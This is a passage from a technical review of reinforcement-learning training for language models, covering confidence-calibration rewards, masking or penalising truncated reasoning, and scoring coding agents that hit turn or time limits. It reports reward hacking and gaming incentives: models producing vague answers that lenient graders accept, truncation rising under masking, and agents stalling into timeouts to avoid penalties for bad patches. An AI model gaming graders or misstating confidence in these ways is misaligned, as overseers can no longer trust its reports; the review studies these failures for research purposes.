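| Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | | | |
| Right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
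| Classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%, so its calibration error on HotpotQA, 0.37, is its error rate. Asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, it named the wrong person with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also made up a name, but gave it 25% confidence, so any reasonable confidence threshold would have kept that name from the user.

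However, stating 62% for every HotpotQA answer would also give almost no calibration error, with a Brier score of about 0.24. RLCR scored 0.21 and the right-or-wrong model 0.37, so most of the improvement came from no longer claiming certainty, and a smaller part from distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. On mathematics, the classifier was clearly better than RLCR at distinguishing them, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, although it needs a second large model. RLCR's advantage over the classifier is more consistent outside the training domain.

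Even there, calibration was poor on some tests, which the averages don't show. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model was right 91% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.30. With accuracy that high, most of the error must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA it was right 12% of the time with an error of 0.34, which must be mostly overconfidence. Its confidence seems to have stayed too close to the middle on both very easy and very hard tests. A pharmacy that set its threshold at 95% would first need to check how often answers given with 95% confidence are right on its own questions.

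The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model used fewer than half as many tokens, and its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the right-or-wrong model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also cut the error from 0.38 to 0.09 on OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 on Qwen3-8B.

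Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a model trained to abstain, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This model matched RLCR's accuracy of 62.1%, but its calibration error was 0.31. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they told the model never to abstain during the test and then asked for a confidence it had never been trained to give. The result shows that abstention training doesn't teach a model to state probabilities, but it doesn't show which model would make better decisions about when to abstain.

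### The repair on questions that caused a collapse

Che and colleagues trained models to report their confidence, using the same mix of questions that had made their models stop answering. They gave correctness a weight of 2 and set the deployment threshold at 82%.

In three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

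Unlike the decision to answer, the stated confidence doesn't get stuck near zero, because its gradient is large whenever it is far from the truth. The gradient is 2(p − q), where p is the model's chance of being right and q is the confidence it states. If q falls to 0 on a question the model gets right 95% of the time, the gradient pushing it back up is 1.9.

The problem returns when the score is flat over a range of confidences. In a simulation, Che and colleagues gave every confidence below the threshold the same score. Training then could not correct a low report, and confidence settled right at the threshold. The score was still technically proper, since an honest report never scored worse than a dishonest one, but below the threshold it scored no better.

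In these runs, a linear formula computed the confidence from the model's internal activations on the question, so the results don't quite test RLCR, where the model writes its confidence as text. A model that writes its confidence has to sample the number, and if it almost always writes "0", it rarely samples a better one to learn from. Che and colleagues expect this to be harmless because language models usually start out overconfident.

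### What stated confidence measures

A threshold on stated confidence is useful only if that confidence tracks correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight existing models, some far larger than those in the RLCR experiments, including GPT-4o and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". The models weren't told about this second step before they gave the rating.

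Stated confidence predicted that later choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average, and the gap was about as large in models that reason at length before answering.

If a model abstains whenever its confidence is low, stated confidence will predict abstention very well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran tested this explanation in the four non-reasoning models using the probability each model gave to its chosen option, which predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. The part of stated confidence that this probability could not account for still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. So stated confidence partly reflected the model's readiness to stand by an answer, which had little to do with whether the answer was correct.

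The check is less convincing for reasoning models, because the option probability is a poor standard for judging stated confidence. In four of the seven comparisons on these models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the option probability did.

This is a problem for a developer who discards an existing model's low-confidence answers, because the filter will partly reproduce the model's own habits of abstaining. The finding is weaker evidence about RLCR, because the experiment didn't train any model to match its confidence to correctness. RLCR did that on HotpotQA, raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. But on GPQA's difficult science questions the same model reached only 0.55, so its confidence was only weakly linked to correctness on material far from its training. Running Kumaran's two-step test on an RLCR model would show whether the training changes what the stated confidence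 measures or mainly lowers it.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR's reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends RLCR from a single answer to a distribution over several. This addresses another weakness Damani and colleagues found: on unfamiliar tests, a model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

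### Confidence in the grader

RLCR trains a model to predict whether the grader will accept its answer. One HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. Exact matching marks that answer wrong, so even a model that was certain Sernas was French would earn a higher reward by stating a low confidence.

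A lenient grader causes the opposite error. KARL's training produced vague replies that a language-model grader could count as correct. Suppose such a grader accepts a vague reply 80% of the time. Under RLCR, the model does best to state 80% confidence in that reply, for an average reward of 0.64, while a precise answer that is right 60% of the time averages 0.36. The model would look well calibrated when measured against the grader's marks. For this reason, Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can check. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers so that their checker would make few mistakes.

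## DAPO and reasoning cut off at the length limit

A stated confidence must refer to an answer, and an output cut off at the length limit usually has none. Outputs are often cut off when developers train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, a common starting point for research, average over 10,000 tokens on difficult competition problems. Yet many training runs begin with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (8K), because long outputs take more computation. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* that training a coding model with a 4K limit instead of 6K saves 40 to 50% of the computation.

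### What a zero can mean

Suppose two attempts at the prime-counting prompt hit the length limit. One has counted correctly up to 4,500 and would have reached the correct answer, 1,229, with more tokens. The other has repeated the same line for thousands of tokens. A right-or-wrong reward gives both 0, even though the first had made no mistakes.

The mistake can have a large effect on the update. Many trainers now weight every token in a batch equally, rather than every output, so a truncated output of 8,000 tokens has four times the influence of a 2,000-token wrong answer with the same advantage.

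Researchers who train simulated robots met this problem earlier. A robot that falls over has ended its episode, because nothing it does afterwards can earn reward. If the simulation stops after 1,000 steps while the robot is still walking, the episode has no natural end, and the robot would have gone on earning reward. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the right treatment depends on why the limit exists. If the limit is part of the task, running out of time is a real ending, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. If the limit only keeps training runs short, the learner should add an estimate of the reward still to come:

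target at a real ending = last reward

target at a cut-off = last reward + γ × estimated value of the last state

Here γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

For a language model, the estimated value would be the probability that the unfinished reasoning leads to the right answer. GRPO doesn't train a model to estimate this, so developers usually either score the output as a failure or mask it. By Pardo and colleagues' reasoning, a zero is fair if the model will face the same limit in use, but misleading if the limit is 8K tokens in training and 32K later.

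### DAPO's mask and graded penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, presents a modified version of GRPO with two ways of handling long outputs. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. By default, a correct answer earned +1 and anything else, including a truncated output, earned −1. They suspected that penalizing truncated outputs was confusing the model by punishing sound reasoning for its length.

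Their first remedy, overlong filtering, masks every truncated output. The second, soft overlong punishment, adds a penalty that grows as an output nears the limit. With a limit of L tokens and a buffer of B tokens before it, the penalty is:

- 0, if the length is at most L − B
- (L − B − length) / B, if the length is between L − B and L
- −1, if the length exceeds L

DAPO sets L to 20,480 and B to 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. An output of 18,432 tokens gets a penalty of (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5. If its answer is correct, the total reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

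| Length in tokens | Penalty | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The longest correct answer still scores higher than the shortest wrong one. Inside the buffer, every additional 1,024 tokens lower the score by 0.25. A correct answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one, so further reasoning raises the expected score only if 1,024 tokens raise the chance of being right by more than 12.5 percentage points. An output that reaches the limit without an answer scores about −2, while a wrong guess before the buffer scores −1, so even a blind guess is better than running out of tokens.

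The researchers added their techniques one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each.

| Training method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + masking truncated outputs | 36% |
| + more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38% |
| + graded length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
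| + replacing groups that are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

Masking added 6 points, or about two problems, and the graded penalty added 3, or about one. Each gain depends on which methods the researchers had already added, so the table doesn't show what the penalty would achieve without the mask. The table also gives only one score per method, and accuracy can vary between training runs.

It's unclear whether the best model used the mask. The documentation of verl, the software behind DAPO, says most experiments, including the best one, ran without the mask because it was "somehow overlapping" with the penalty. The blogger kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, quotes this passage and objects that the two techniques do different things. The penalty lowers the reward for long outputs, while the mask only removes them from the update.

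### Averaging before or after removal

In GRPO, the effect of masking depends on whether the truncated outputs count towards the group average. For example, a group might have one correct answer, one wrong answer and two truncated outputs, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Output | No masking | Average, then mask | Mask, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1 |
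| Truncated | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

If all four outputs count, the advantages are the same as in the prime-counting group with one correct answer. If the trainer first removes the truncated outputs, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

The advantages of the two finished outputs add up to +1.15 when averaging comes first and to 0 when masking comes first. Averaging first still gives the model some push towards finishing, because the truncated outputs lower the baseline that finished outputs are compared with. If one parameter controlled only whether an output finished, and half of all outputs did, averaging first would push that parameter towards finishing, but only half as hard as training without masking would. Masking first wouldn't push it at all.

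He and colleagues compared all three options at Skywork AI. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with an 8K limit and 16 outputs per problem. In their training with this limit, about 40% of outputs were truncated at the start. Since a truncated output earns 0, the average reward on a problem is

share of outputs that finish × accuracy of the finished outputs

Without masking, training raised this product mainly by increasing the share of outputs that finished. During the first 100 steps, the share of truncated outputs fell sharply, and so did the accuracy of finished outputs. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the model began to finish harder problems, which then counted towards the average.

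When the researchers masked before averaging, the accuracy of finished outputs rose as intended. But truncation kept increasing and overall training accuracy fell, which they describe as a form of reward hacking. Averaging before masking gave results between those of the other two methods, as the calculation above suggests.

Skywork then tested the models on AIME 2024 with a 32K limit, which rarely truncates responses. All three methods reached the same accuracy, and the model trained without masking used fewer tokens, so Skywork left masking out of its final training method.

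Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, explain mathematically why masking first can increase truncation. They studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second model, called the critic, to predict the reward. The critic's prediction V serves as the baseline. If the critic never sees truncated outputs, it learns to predict the average reward R of finished outputs, and the expected update becomes

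average over finished outputs of [(R − V) × gradient of log-probability] = gradient of (average reward of finished outputs)

This update improves the second factor in the product, accuracy among finished outputs, and ignores the first, the share of outputs that finish. A model that finishes 90% of its outputs and gets half of those right scores 45% overall. One that finishes 10% and gets 80% of those right scores 8%, yet the update favours it. Masking truncated outputs before computing the group mean in GRPO has much the same effect, with the group mean in place of the critic.

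Zhou and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 difficult programming problems with a limit of about 32K tokens. When they masked truncated outputs for both the language model and the critic, the reward for finished outputs rose while the truncated share approached 100%. With no mask, the reward collapsed repeatedly. The best of the three options was to mask truncated outputs for the language model but show them to the critic, which corresponds to averaging before masking in GRPO. Even then, two of three repeated runs collapsed. The full EasyPPO method, which also reduces noise in the critic's training, stayed stable in all three runs.

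### When the limit is longer

Skywork's comparison covered only an 8K training limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) compared masking truncated outputs with giving them a negative reward as the limit for a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 8K to 16K, 24K and 32K. Masking clearly helped at 8K, where about 30% of outputs were truncated at first. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K.

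With a 32K limit, the model did better without masking. The researchers tested both versions with limits of 32K and 64K on two years of AIME problems and two editions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Last training stage | Test limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 32K | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
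| No masking | 32K | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Masking | 64K | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| No masking | 64K | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

The AIME differences of 0.6 and 1.2 points are small enough to be chance, since Liu, Yang and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.7 points for their AIME 2024 scores. The difference of about 3 points on the newer programming test is more convincing. The model trained without masking also wrote more concisely, which helps under a 32K limit.

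This pattern partly fits the distinction between real and artificial limits. An 8K training limit cuts off reasoning that the model could finish in the 32K test, whereas the 32K training limit matches the test. But if that were the whole explanation, the masked model should have caught up when given 64K tokens. It narrowed the gap on three of the four tests but didn't lead on any.

The comparison also doesn't show how a model would do if it were trained without masking at every stage. Each stage started from the best model of the previous stage, which the researchers had trained with masking. The advantage of training without masking at 32K may therefore come from correcting long-windedness that earlier masking had allowed. It is unclear why Skywork and NVIDIA got different results at 8K, though they used different starting models and training questions.

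Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a base model and one already tuned to follow instructions. Masking truncated outputs helped substantially with an 8K limit but much less with a 20K limit. Many of the outputs truncated at 8K contained extended reasoning that hadn't broken down, while more of those truncated at 20K were repeating themselves or failing to stop. A zero is therefore more often deserved at the longer limit, which could explain why masking helps less there.

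In the instruction-tuned model, the share of truncated outputs that were stuck in repetition grew during training, but with masking it was lower and stayed stable. Liu, Liu and colleagues suggest that masking helped the model learn when to stop. But the share could also be lower because masking allowed more long, non-repetitive outputs, even if the number of repetitive ones didn't change. At the 20K limit, the models trained with masking did write longer outputs.

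### Does masking remove the pressure to stop?

kalomaze argues against masking at any limit. Nobody removes long outputs when people use the model, so training shouldn't ignore them. A model has no reason to avoid an outcome that never affects its training. If long outputs are undesirable, the reward should say so, either by counting truncation as a failure or by using DAPO's graded penalty without the mask. The objection applies to outcomes that the model can influence, so it has less force when a server fault ends a run.

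The essay's main example is Open-R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. The Open-R1 team called masking essential for stability, but later found that rewards rose while test results got worse. The team reported that increasing the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 128 fixed the problem. kalomaze doubts this, because one of the test curves for the largest batch also seemed to be starting to decline. The essay attributes the decline to masking because it removes long outputs, which are more common on hard problems, but concedes that too many other factors could explain it. Open-R1 is therefore much weaker evidence against masking than the Skywork and EasyPPO comparisons.

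The essay also criticises DAPO for computing the group average before masking, since outputs that the trainer then ignores still affect the baseline. That is inconsistent, but removing the truncated outputs first would make kalomaze's main concern worse, because their effect on the baseline preserves some pressure to finish.

Supporters of masking reply that penalties discourage the longer reasoning that hard problems need. GRPO doesn't directly compare a long solution to a hard problem with a short solution to an easy one, but what the model learns about length on one problem can still affect its solutions to others.

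The danger is clearest when a truncated output scores lower than a wrong answer. Suppose the model produces three short wrong answers to a hard problem, each scored −1, and one truncated output scored −2. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and the truncated output gets −1.73, so training reinforces short wrong answers. The complete DAPO method avoids this by discarding groups with no correct answer. Scoring both wrong and truncated outputs zero also avoids it, because every output in the group then has the same reward.

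Masking can also weaken training on hard problems. If seven of eight outputs hit the limit and the trainer removes them before averaging the rewards, the remaining output has nothing to be compared with, and the group provides no training signal. If that output was correct, averaging the rewards before removing the other seven would have reinforced it strongly.

Skywork's results suggest that the harm from penalising long reasoning can be temporary. During the 8K training stage without masking, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average output fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 when tested with a 32K limit, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 held steady. Both length and accuracy rose when the researchers raised the training limit. In a separate comparison, a model that moved from 8K to 16K during training reached about the same accuracy as one trained at 16K throughout, and took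 around 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps.

Models can also adapt quickly to a limit when few outputs exceed it. In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward and a limit of only 3,072 tokens. The limit truncated about a tenth of the outputs at first, but that share soon dropped and stayed low. The researchers note that a larger limit might still help models that depend on longer reasoning.

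### Choosing which outputs to mask or penalise

Giving long outputs a zero is useful when the goal is shorter reasoning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward of 1 only for answers that are both correct and within a length threshold. A correct answer one token over the threshold gets 0, so the trainer has to choose a threshold long enough for the problems that matter.

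*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) instead limits the pressure to problems the model already solves reliably. If every output in a group is correct, the method cuts off any that are unusually long for the group and scores them again. An output that loses its answer this way earns 0, which discourages unnecessary length. If any output is wrong, the method leaves the group alone. This protects long reasoning on problems the model is still learning to solve, but does nothing to stop repetition on problems the model can't solve.

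Li and colleagues apply a similar idea to masking when training their coding models. They mask an output that reaches the length limit only if it is correct or incomplete, doesn't appear to be repeating itself, and is selected by a random draw. The repetition test compares the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. As described, it would miss many loops, including an exact loop of 100 tokens, because the two stretches would start at different points in the loop.

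The random draw matters because even partial masking strongly affected length. When the researchers masked 30% of the eligible outputs, length grew about as fast as when they masked every truncated output. Full masking made accuracy rise quickly and then fall quickly. Selective masking gave more stable training and higher final accuracy than either full masking or none. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that full masking also led to collapse in coding agents that work over many steps.

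With selective masking and a 4K limit, Li and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 23.3% of the problems on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 20.4% for their version of DAPO. But they also changed how randomly the model chose its tokens during training, so masking may account for only part of that gain.

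## DeepSWE and SWE-Master: coding agents that run out of time or steps

Unlike reasoning cut off at the length limit, an interrupted coding agent leaves something to grade, because it edits files as it goes.

The agent starts with a copy of the code repository and a description of a bug or missing feature. On each turn it writes some reasoning, calls a tool to open a file, change some lines or run a command, and reads the output. A run often takes dozens of turns. When the agent considers the work finished, it submits its changes, called a patch, and a grader runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests failed before the fix and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. The usual reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

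A run can also end because the agent has used up its turns, its time or its context (the amount of text the model can work with at once). The grader could still test the files as the agent left them. DeepSWE ignored those files in training, while SWE-Master graded them.

### DeepSWE's compact filtering

*DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent that Together AI and the Agentica team trained from the open model Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning. In 200 training steps, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues, rose from 23% to 42%.

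The developers extended DAPO's mask to agents and called the result compact filtering. It masks every run that fills its context, reaches the maximum number of steps or exceeds 20 minutes of generation, even if the patch would have passed.

Their main reason is that an agent can fix a bug without knowing it. It might find the right patch within ten steps and then edit random files until time runs out. If the tests still pass, rewarding the run reinforces the random edits along with the fix, because every token in the run gets the same advantage. The developers think such habits build up until training collapses. Rewarding only deliberate submissions should also encourage the agent to test its work before submitting it.

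This is a good reason to withhold the reward from unsubmitted patches, but not to exempt those runs from a penalty, because a score of 0 without a mask would also withhold the reward. Compact filtering also does nothing about an agent that fixes the bug, edits random files and then submits.

Together AI compared training curves for Qwen3-14B with and without the filter and concluded that filtering "prevents or delays" collapse. That wording leaves open whether the filtered run would have collapsed later, and the text gives no figures for the size or timing of the difference. A second chart shows responses getting shorter while the number of steps rose, so the agent was thinking less at each step. The text doesn't quantify this change either, and the chart covers only a run with filtering, so it can't show that the filter caused the change.

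DeepSWE's context limit in training may have made masking more reasonable. rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example*, part of the documentation for Agentica's training software, describes a training script with a 16K context, but the developers tested the agent with 64K. Many runs that hit the limit in training could therefore have continued under the test limit.

### SWE-Master's forced submission and half credit

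Researchers at Renmin University of China and the recruitment company BOSS Zhipin wanted to reward unfinished work. To build their agent, *SWE-Master*, they first trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to imitate successful runs by stronger models, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 57.8%. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, limiting each run to 150 turns, 108K tokens and 90 minutes.

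Early in this second stage, the agent often kept writing tests and changing code without ever submitting. About 20% of runs hit a limit and scored 0. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

The researchers tested the patches from these interrupted runs and found that 24.3% solved the issue, so about 5% of all runs solved the issue but received no reward. They mainly blame underconfidence, which led the agent to keep checking a finished fix. In other cases, the agent wrote tests so strict that its own correct patch couldn't pass them.

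Their remedy is to submit the current patch automatically when a run hits a limit:

| How the run ends | Patch passes | Patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent submits | 1 | 0 |
| A turn, token or time limit ends the run | 0.5 | 0 |

The trainer masks runs that fail because a container didn't start. The agent sees a message after every turn giving the current step, the maximum number of steps and the number remaining.

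With these changes, the average training reward rose steadily from 0.35, and the agent scored 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified. If the 20% and 24.3% figures held at the start of that run, about 41% of submitted patches passed. In that case, an interrupted patch was about 60% as likely to pass as a submitted one, so treating all interrupted runs as failures discarded a lot of good work.

### When does it pay to keep working?

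If the current patch has probability q of passing, submitting it earns q on average. Working until the limit earns half the probability that the final patch passes, so it is better only if the extra work more than doubles the chance of success. An agent with a 20% chance would need to get above 40%. An agent that already has a 50% chance can't gain by running into the limit, because even certain success would earn only 0.5.

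But the agent can also keep working and submit just before the limit for full credit, which the remaining-steps message makes easy. The rule therefore discourages overrunning the limit but doesn't penalize using nearly all the turns.

In tests with a 150-turn limit, the trained agent's runs were most often 120 to 140 turns long, while the version before reinforcement learning tended to submit earlier. Some of the extra work was probably unnecessary. After further training with better code-navigation tools, the average run fell from 111 turns to 92, and the success rate barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.0%. The message counts only turns, so an agent can still hit the token or time limit without warning.

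Masking creates a different incentive. For example, in a group of four runs, an agent might submit patches in two and be interrupted by a limit in the other two. In each pair, one patch passes the tests and the other fails. Both teams calculate a run's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other runs from that run's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. *SWE-Master* describes DeepSWE's rule as still counting a masked run as 0 in that average.

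| Run | Plain zero for hitting a limit | Zero and masked | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted, passes | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| Submitted, fails | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| Interrupted, would pass | −0.33 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Interrupted, would fail | −0.33 | 0 | −0.50 |

Under masking, the interrupted run with a bad patch does not receive the −0.33 it would have received for submitting. If the other runs have an average reward of b, a submitted patch with probability q of passing has an average advantage of q − b, while a timeout has an advantage of 0. The agent therefore does better to run out of time when q is below b. A timeout then works like an abstention, with a break-even confidence equal to the success rate of the other runs.

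Masking makes stalling attractive only if the agent can tell that its current patch is worse than usual. Interrupted runs lower the average, so submitted runs as a whole still gain.

Half credit removes this escape, since a failing patch scores 0 whether or not the agent submits it. But it can also reinforce a failure to submit. If the only passing patch in a group comes from an interrupted run, that run gets the highest advantage, and training reinforces everything the agent did in it. Not dividing advantages by the standard deviation weakens this effect, since the division would give that run the same advantage whether it scored 0.5 or 1.

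Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, object to masking for another reason. The longest runs of their 72-billion-parameter agent were often stuck in loops, and masking those runs removes the examples that would teach the agent to avoid looping. Loops can then become more common, though they don't report by how much.

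Golubev and colleagues use DAPO's graded length penalty, counted in steps instead of tokens. On the last step, a patch that passes earns 0 and one that fails earns −1. A bad patch submitted early earns 0, so an agent that expects to fail scores higher by submitting early. They also recognise the more general problem that rewarding only success encourages agents to submit a patch "at any cost", and they argue that agents in real use need to recognise when to abstain.

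### Conflicting results on masking

SWE-Master trained its agent under both DeepSWE's masking rule and its own half-credit rule. The reward declined under masking until training collapsed, but under half credit it rose steadily and the runs grew longer.

This comparison appears only as training curves, without test scores for the masked version. The curves may use slightly different scales, because an interrupted run with a passing patch adds 0.5 to one curve and nothing to the other. But at the rate of such runs seen early in training, that would raise the average by only about 0.02, far too little to explain a collapse.

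The researchers think masking worked for DeepSWE because its training tasks were easier and it had no imitation stage. The turn and token limits may matter too. SWE-Master had similar limits in training (150 turns and 108K tokens) and in the test (150 turns and 128K tokens), so masking removed the training penalty for a failure that would also count against the agent in the test. This was less true of DeepSWE, because its training context was short.

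In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to repair bugs in scientific simulation programs, with limits of 50 turns and about 65,000 tokens. Interrupted runs scored 0 whether or not they were masked, and masked runs still counted in the group average.

| | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.34, rising to 0.57, then falling to 0.08 | 0.49, rising to 0.91 |
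| Tokens per turn | 1,125, falling to 327 | 1,095, rising to 1,165 |

Geng and colleagues explain the collapse as a feedback loop. The zeros penalised long runs, so the agent wrote less on each turn. More runs then reached the turn limit, which produced more zeros. With the mask, the agent learned to finish instead of stalling. On one of the two simulation programs, the share of interrupted runs fell from 39.5% to 6.6%, and the average reward on 14 held-out tasks rose from 0.36 to 0.86.

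This experiment compares masking with a score of zero, not with half credit. The instructions also gave the agent unusual help by naming the file, the line and the kind of edit needed, so it was probably less likely to wander or give up than an agent facing an ordinary GitHub issue. The researchers didn't measure how much results vary between repeated runs.

Masking can also fail when useful runs often hit the limit. In a training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), masking removed most of the batch. This left too few attempts in each group to compare, and the reward stopped improving. The fix was to raise the limit so that good runs could finish.

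Giving unfinished runs a zero doesn't always cause a collapse. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required the agent to submit and gave 0 to any run that used up its turns or tokens, without masking it. Its version of Qwen3.5-4B improved from 47.4% to 62.0% on a 483-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified.

An earlier version, which also gave a zero to runs that ran out of time or steps, had collapsed in a test on 160 tasks. Stricter checks on the format of tool calls prevented that collapse, and the researchers also had to correct mismatches between the software that generated the runs and the software that trained the agent on them. The treatment of interrupted runs is therefore only one of several things that can destabilise training.

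In later runs, Liu, Wang and colleagues gave a reward of −1 for a malformed tool call or a single response cut off midway, but kept the reward at 0 when the agent used up its turns or total token budget. They regarded those attempts as honest and didn't want to discourage exploration.

*FrogNano* (2026), a coding agent from Microsoft Research, started from the same Qwen model. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, its training reward gives partial credit to correct runs that hit a limit, as SWE-Master's does, and the agent scores 61.5% on SWE-bench Verified. The two agents reached nearly the same score with different rules for running out of time or steps. Their training tasks, tools and algorithms also differed, so the rule may still affect the score.

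### A direct comparison of the rules

A direct test would train the same starting model on the same tasks under each scoring rule (a plain zero, a masked zero and half credit), with several runs per rule. It would then compare the trained models' success on held-out tasks, all graded the same way.

SWE-Master comes closest to comparing all three rules. It describes results for each, but its curves cover only masking and half credit, so the evidence for collapse under a plain zero is the paper's written account. Half credit differs from masking both by rewarding good unfinished patches and by letting training discourage runs that end with bad ones. A plain zero does only the second, so comparing all three rules would help show which change prevented the collapse.

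The experiment should also vary the starting model, because neither team reports trying half credit on DeepSWE's model and tasks, where masking seemed to help. It should vary the limits too. Training some agents with the test's limits and others with much shorter ones would show whether masking helps mainly when the training limit is artificial.

The researchers would also need to track how often the agent submits, because this can change suddenly. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tried another team's public training recipe, the share of runs that ended in a submission fell from 96% to 61%, and the success rate dropped to 36%. The drop was quick, and the reward recovered within two updates. Researchers who recorded only final scores would miss such an episode, and those who stopped training during the drop could mistake it for a permanent collapse.

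## CANOPY: crashes caused by the agent and crashes caused by the servers

A run that reaches a turn limit ends for a known reason, but when a run crashes, the reward function may receive only an error message or no reply, whether the agent wrote an endless loop or a server failed. A score of 0 is fair for the endless loop but misleading if the server failed.

The distinction mattered less when models wrote one short program at a time. *CodeRL* (2022), a Salesforce method for training models on programming problems, gave −1 to a program that didn't compile, −0.6 to one that crashed, −0.3 to one that ran but failed a test, and +1 to one that passed every test. It treated every crash as the program's fault, which is usually correct for a short program running alone.

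Agents work for dozens of turns on shared servers, so even faults that are rare at each step can affect many runs. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into an agent's training at a rate of 0.5% per step, and about 9% of runs hit at least one. At the same rate, about 19% of runs would be affected if they lasted 42 turns, the average in the CANOPY experiments described next. With 32 runs per task, nearly every group would include at least one run with a fault.

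### How CANOPY assigns blame

CANOPY is a training method for agents that work over many turns. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which the agent completes tasks by writing and running Python. A run earns 1 if the final state of the apps passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. In February 2026 the trained model topped AppWorld's public leaderboard, completing 86.9% of the tasks in the standard test set.

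Because the agent can run any code it likes, it can cause nearly every kind of failure that the servers can. CANOPY's server software therefore tries to identify the cause of each crash:

| The run scores 0 | The trainer drops the run |
|---|---|
| The agent's code loops forever, or its pattern of requests causes a timeout. | The server process crashes or stops responding. |
| The agent's own code uses up the run's memory. | The server runs out of memory because of another run on the same machine. |
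| The agent's requests corrupt the data of its own run only. | Corrupted data spreads from one run to another. |
| | A request fails because of a fault in the infrastructure. |

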